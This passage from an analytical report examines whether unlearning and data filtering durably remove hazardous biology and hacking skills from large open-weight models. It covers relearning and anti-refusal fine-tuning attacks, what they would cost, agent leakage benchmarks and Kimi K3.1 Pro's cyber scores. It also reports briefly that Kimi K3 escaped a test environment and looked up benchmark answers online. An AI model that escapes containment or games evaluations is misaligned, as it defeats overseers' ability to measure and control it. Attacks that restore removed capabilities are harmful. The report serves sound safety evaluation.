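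There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture of experts with about 47 billion parameters, and its biology score fell nearly as low as those of the two dense models they unlearned. This shows that RMU can suppress knowledge in a mixture of experts, but they didn't fine-tune the model afterwards to test whether the suppression lasts.

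### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Frontier models also go through much more reinforcement learning. In this process, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. The resulting models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, whereas most recovery experiments require a model to pick one of four options immediately.

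Longer reasoning should make unlearning less effective, because it gives a model more opportunity to infer the knowledge that was removed. In an OpenAI test, however, taking the most common answer from several independent attempts by a fine-tuned model did not improve its scores on biology questions. This is limited evidence against the prediction, because voting is a weak substitute for longer reasoning and the model had not unlearned anything.

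Most relearning attacks train on written text, and good text may be hard to find. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's attempts, which a program can often do for a hacking exercise but rarely for a biology experiment. A shortage of text is therefore probably less of an obstacle to attackers in cybersecurity than in biology.

However, this kind of training can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

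$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63% when p is 1%, but 1% when p is 0.01%. An attacker could use reinforcement learning to quickly amplify a hidden skill that still appears occasionally, but if the skill had been removed, the training would have almost no successes to reward. Reinforcement learning might therefore be a good way to distinguish hidden skills from removed ones, including skills such as programming that retraining on T can't test.

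### Tools that supply missing facts

A model that can search the web doesn't need to know a fact to use it. Models trained on filtered data answer well when the relevant text is in the prompt, and a search tool lets them fetch that text themselves. They can be persistent in looking for information. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that the earlier Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

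Tools therefore make removal less protective than a test without them suggests, at least for published facts. Removal might still slow a model down. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than other people at finding answers in their own field, and the same may be true of language models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. One could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and compare them on long, realistic tasks. If both did equally well, removing the knowledge would have achieved very little.

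In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in agents, models that use tools over several steps. They invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer, and put 1,000 of them in the forget set. In each experiment, they placed the personal details in only one location: the model's weights, its prompt, or a searchable store of documents or records.

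They then looked for the secrets in six kinds of output, including the agent's written reasoning, the results its tools returned, its final answer, and a summary they asked for afterwards. A question counted as a leak if any of the six contained the secret:

$$\text{Leak rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\max_{c}\,\ell_c(q).$$

N is the number of questions, and ℓ<sub>c</sub>(q) is 1 if output c reveals the secret for question q and 0 otherwise. Earlier benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE score only the model's answer.

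When the secrets were in the weights, none of the twenty published unlearning methods demonstrably removed them. After some methods, the agent still revealed the secret when asked. Others broke the agent or left it behaving differently from a model that had never learned the secrets. The only intervention that made the agent forget selectively works by corrupting the model's input as it runs. That could work on a company's own servers, but anyone running a downloaded model can leave it out.

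*K-Bench* also includes an example of damage that looks like forgetting. As a control, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other people's details but not the target's. The agent then failed to follow its instructions on 92.8% of questions, and none of its outputs leaked anything, even when the secret was in its prompt or database.

*K-Bench* doesn't show what happens at frontier scale, because all the unlearned models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues also tested eight models hosted by other companies, but without unlearning. In the experiments on weights, they switched off the models' built-in reasoning mode. They asked a fixed set of questions and didn't fine-tune the unlearned models, so the benchmark measures leakage rather than recovery, and a stronger attack could only reveal more.

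In its tests, agents leaked secrets stored outside the weights on 22% to 86% of questions. That figure needs careful interpretation, because no change to a model's weights can delete a record from a database. With hazardous knowledge, agents ordinarily have access to information outside the weights, since the attacker decides which documents they can read.

### Skills built from harmless parts

Most recovery experiments remove separate facts, while a cyberattack takes a long series of steps, many of them ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training data that a filter correctly passed as harmless. If they can, removing hazardous text would probably work less well in larger models.

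The best evidence so far comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

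Reports differ on when the removal took place. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) mentions only the "training corpus" and the reinforcement learning environments. Maier places the first removal in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training of a chatbot or agent. This fits Moonshot's description of K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose pretraining was already complete.

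The removal was therefore late data filtering. It wasn't unlearning, because Moonshot didn't train the model to lose anything. It also wasn't comparable to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.), which filtered the data from the start. Any security knowledge K3 picked up in pretraining is probably still in K3.1 Pro's weights.

Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test built from real software flaws. The model gets the source code, a hint, and up to three attempts to exploit each flaw in an isolated environment. Moonshot produced the scores itself, and Constantin reports them.

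| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The further training added 57.2 points without the removal, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth. This may understate the effect somewhat because the test was nearly saturated. With the removal, the model failed 19% of tasks, twice the 9.5% it failed without it.

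Extra attempts could make up for much of the difference. As a rough guide, if every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, a score of 81% within three attempts would mean 42% per attempt, and five attempts would be enough to pass 90.5%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the hardest would need many more attempts, but an attacker who has the weights can keep trying.

The score may have risen from 33.3% to 81% after the removal because the model built the skill from harmless programming exercises, or because better general training helped it use security knowledge left over from pretraining. Moonshot's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because both versions started from the same base model. That would require repeating the comparison on a base model that had never seen security material. Under either explanation, removing the obvious material late in training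 left most of the ability in place.

### Has anyone tested recovery in Kimi K3.1 Pro?

Shortly before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, Antipov wrote that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore the weakened ability. No test of this seems to have appeared by 9 December.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the released model on three simulated corporate networks. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic had introduced in June, though neither completed the hardest network. The institute wrote that "we did not need to jailbreak or modify it", as quoted in Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

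The evaluators didn't change the weights, so this was not a recovery experiment. The result suggests that recovery is a minor issue for this model, because so much ability was left. General progress had added far more ability than the removal took away. In July, British and American government evaluators had given Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The two assessments used different tests, so comparing their scores doesn't give an exact measure of the improvement.

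A proper recovery test would also be hard for outsiders to run. To calculate a recovery rate, they would need the version that scored 90.5%, fine-tuned in the same way as the released one. Moonshot has both versions and the benchmark, so it could run the test itself.

### Attackers with larger budgets

Many of the attacks on small models cost less than $100. A government or a criminal group could spend thousands of times as much, trying more training settings and collecting better data. Testing a defence only against cheap attacks therefore makes it look stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best defences have survived only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them.

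On the other hand, the same attack costs more on a larger model. One of the biggest attacks on *Deep Ignorance* trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens, for an estimated cost of under $100. Computation grows with the number of parameters used per token, so the same attack on K3.1 Pro would take about

$$\frac{104}{6.9} \approx 15$$

times as much, or up to $1,500 if the chips worked equally efficiently.

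In a 16-bit format, the larger model's weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 70 H100 chips before training began. The smaller model's weights fit on one. But even if the extra hardware and engineering made the attack 100 times as expensive, it would cost about $150,000, so model size may deter casual attackers but not well-funded ones. This estimate assumes that the larger model needs the same number of training tokens as the smaller one, which nobody has tested at this scale.

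### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

The closest published experiment on a large model is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. The model has about 117 billion parameters, but because it is a mixture of experts, it uses only about 5 billion per token, fewer than Llama-3-8B does.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took an open-weight model that had not yet been released and tried to make it as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars of computing time but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering unsafe requests, which cut refusals almost to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser and on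 hacking exercises in a programming environment.

Overall, the fine-tuned model did worse in both subjects than a version of OpenAI's o3 that doesn't refuse requests, although the two were about equal on biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. In biology, it generally did better than three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but by small margins. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group judged the model to be below its "High" risk level in both subjects. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

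Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools, which makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. This bias doesn't undermine their reassuring conclusion, but the conclusion applies only to gpt-oss, and o3 is no longer close to the frontier.

The study measured how capable the model could become, but it didn't test unlearning. OpenAI had not made the model unlearn anything, so there was no forget set or pre-unlearning model from which to calculate how much lost knowledge returned. Some of the increase came from removing refusals, since the released model scored zero on one biology test by declining to answer.

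Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss provides a little evidence about data filtering, because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The study compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved those datasets. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the success of filtering depends on how developers do it.

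Halving a dataset is a weak intervention in any case. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer deletes each with a probability of one half, the chance that all ten disappear is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}.$$

The result therefore doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the strong filter was meant to remove every document on the subject. Wallace and colleagues also note a more hopeful reading, that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology data.

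### What a small-model result can establish

If an unlearning method is claimed to remove knowledge from language models, one small model in which the knowledge returns is enough to refute the claim. Small models are therefore useful for rejecting methods, and most of the firm results in this field are rejections. RMU, for example, failed on Zephyr, Llama and Qwen models under attacks designed by separate groups.

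There is good reason to expect that an unlearning method that fails on a small model would also fail on K3.1 Pro, though the small-model failure doesn't prove it. Developers keep unlearning gentle to protect general ability, and gentle changes are often easy to reverse. They would have the same reason to be gentle with a larger model. Larger models may, however, store subjects more separately, which would let a developer unlearn more aggressively without doing much damage. That is plausible, since larger models did keep more of their other knowledge after unlearning TOFU's fictional authors. But a developer who relies on this possibility should have to demonstrate it on the large model.

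Success is much weaker evidence. Say that a method survives every attack on 20 small models. If those were a random sample of some larger group, then with 95% confidence the method would fail on fewer than 14% of the group, because

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, long reasoning and a web browser doesn't belong to that group, so the calculation doesn't apply to it. Results don't even transfer reliably between small models. In *K-Bench*, the best unlearning method depended on the base model, although all three base models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

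The attacks may not transfer either. A model too weak to solve any hacking exercises gains nothing from reinforcement learning on them, so a small model could pass this test merely by being incapable. The same attack might work well on a frontier model.

### What developers and risk frameworks can infer

Many AI companies have risk frameworks that limit how dangerous a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards. For an open-weight model, that limit should apply to the abilities that remain after a serious attack. Casper and colleagues therefore call for testing models under fine-tuning and other modifications before release.

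Unlearning should change a release decision only if the original model is above the limit and the unlearned model stays below it after such an attack. Small-model experiments can't establish the second condition. If the attacked model goes above the limit, the developer can say only that unlearning made misuse more expensive, and has to show that the added cost is enough to matter. Casper and colleagues doubt whether it will be, because even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

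Few developers publish the evidence needed for this decision. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned curating the training data for safety, none mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss came with tampering tests. Developers may do such work without reporting it, but without a common standard, they have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in the usual tests.

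Developers are in the best position to fill this gap, because they have the original model, the unlearned one and enough computing power to attack both. They could also let selected outside testers fine-tune the model on company servers before releasing the weights, which is irreversible. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service for almost two weeks before it published the weights, and Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of gradual release as a chance to watch for problems.

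Without such tests, even a cautious developer can base a release decision on the wrong score. Moonshot says that it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot justified the release on the grounds that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's in-house test, the released version also scored below DeepSeek's open model, 81.0% against 85.7%. But anyone can now fine-tune K3.1 Pro, and if fine-tuning restored the unfiltered version's score of 90.5%, it would overtake DeepSeek's model. To apply its policy, Moonshot therefore needs to compare the other models with K3.1 Pro after an attack.
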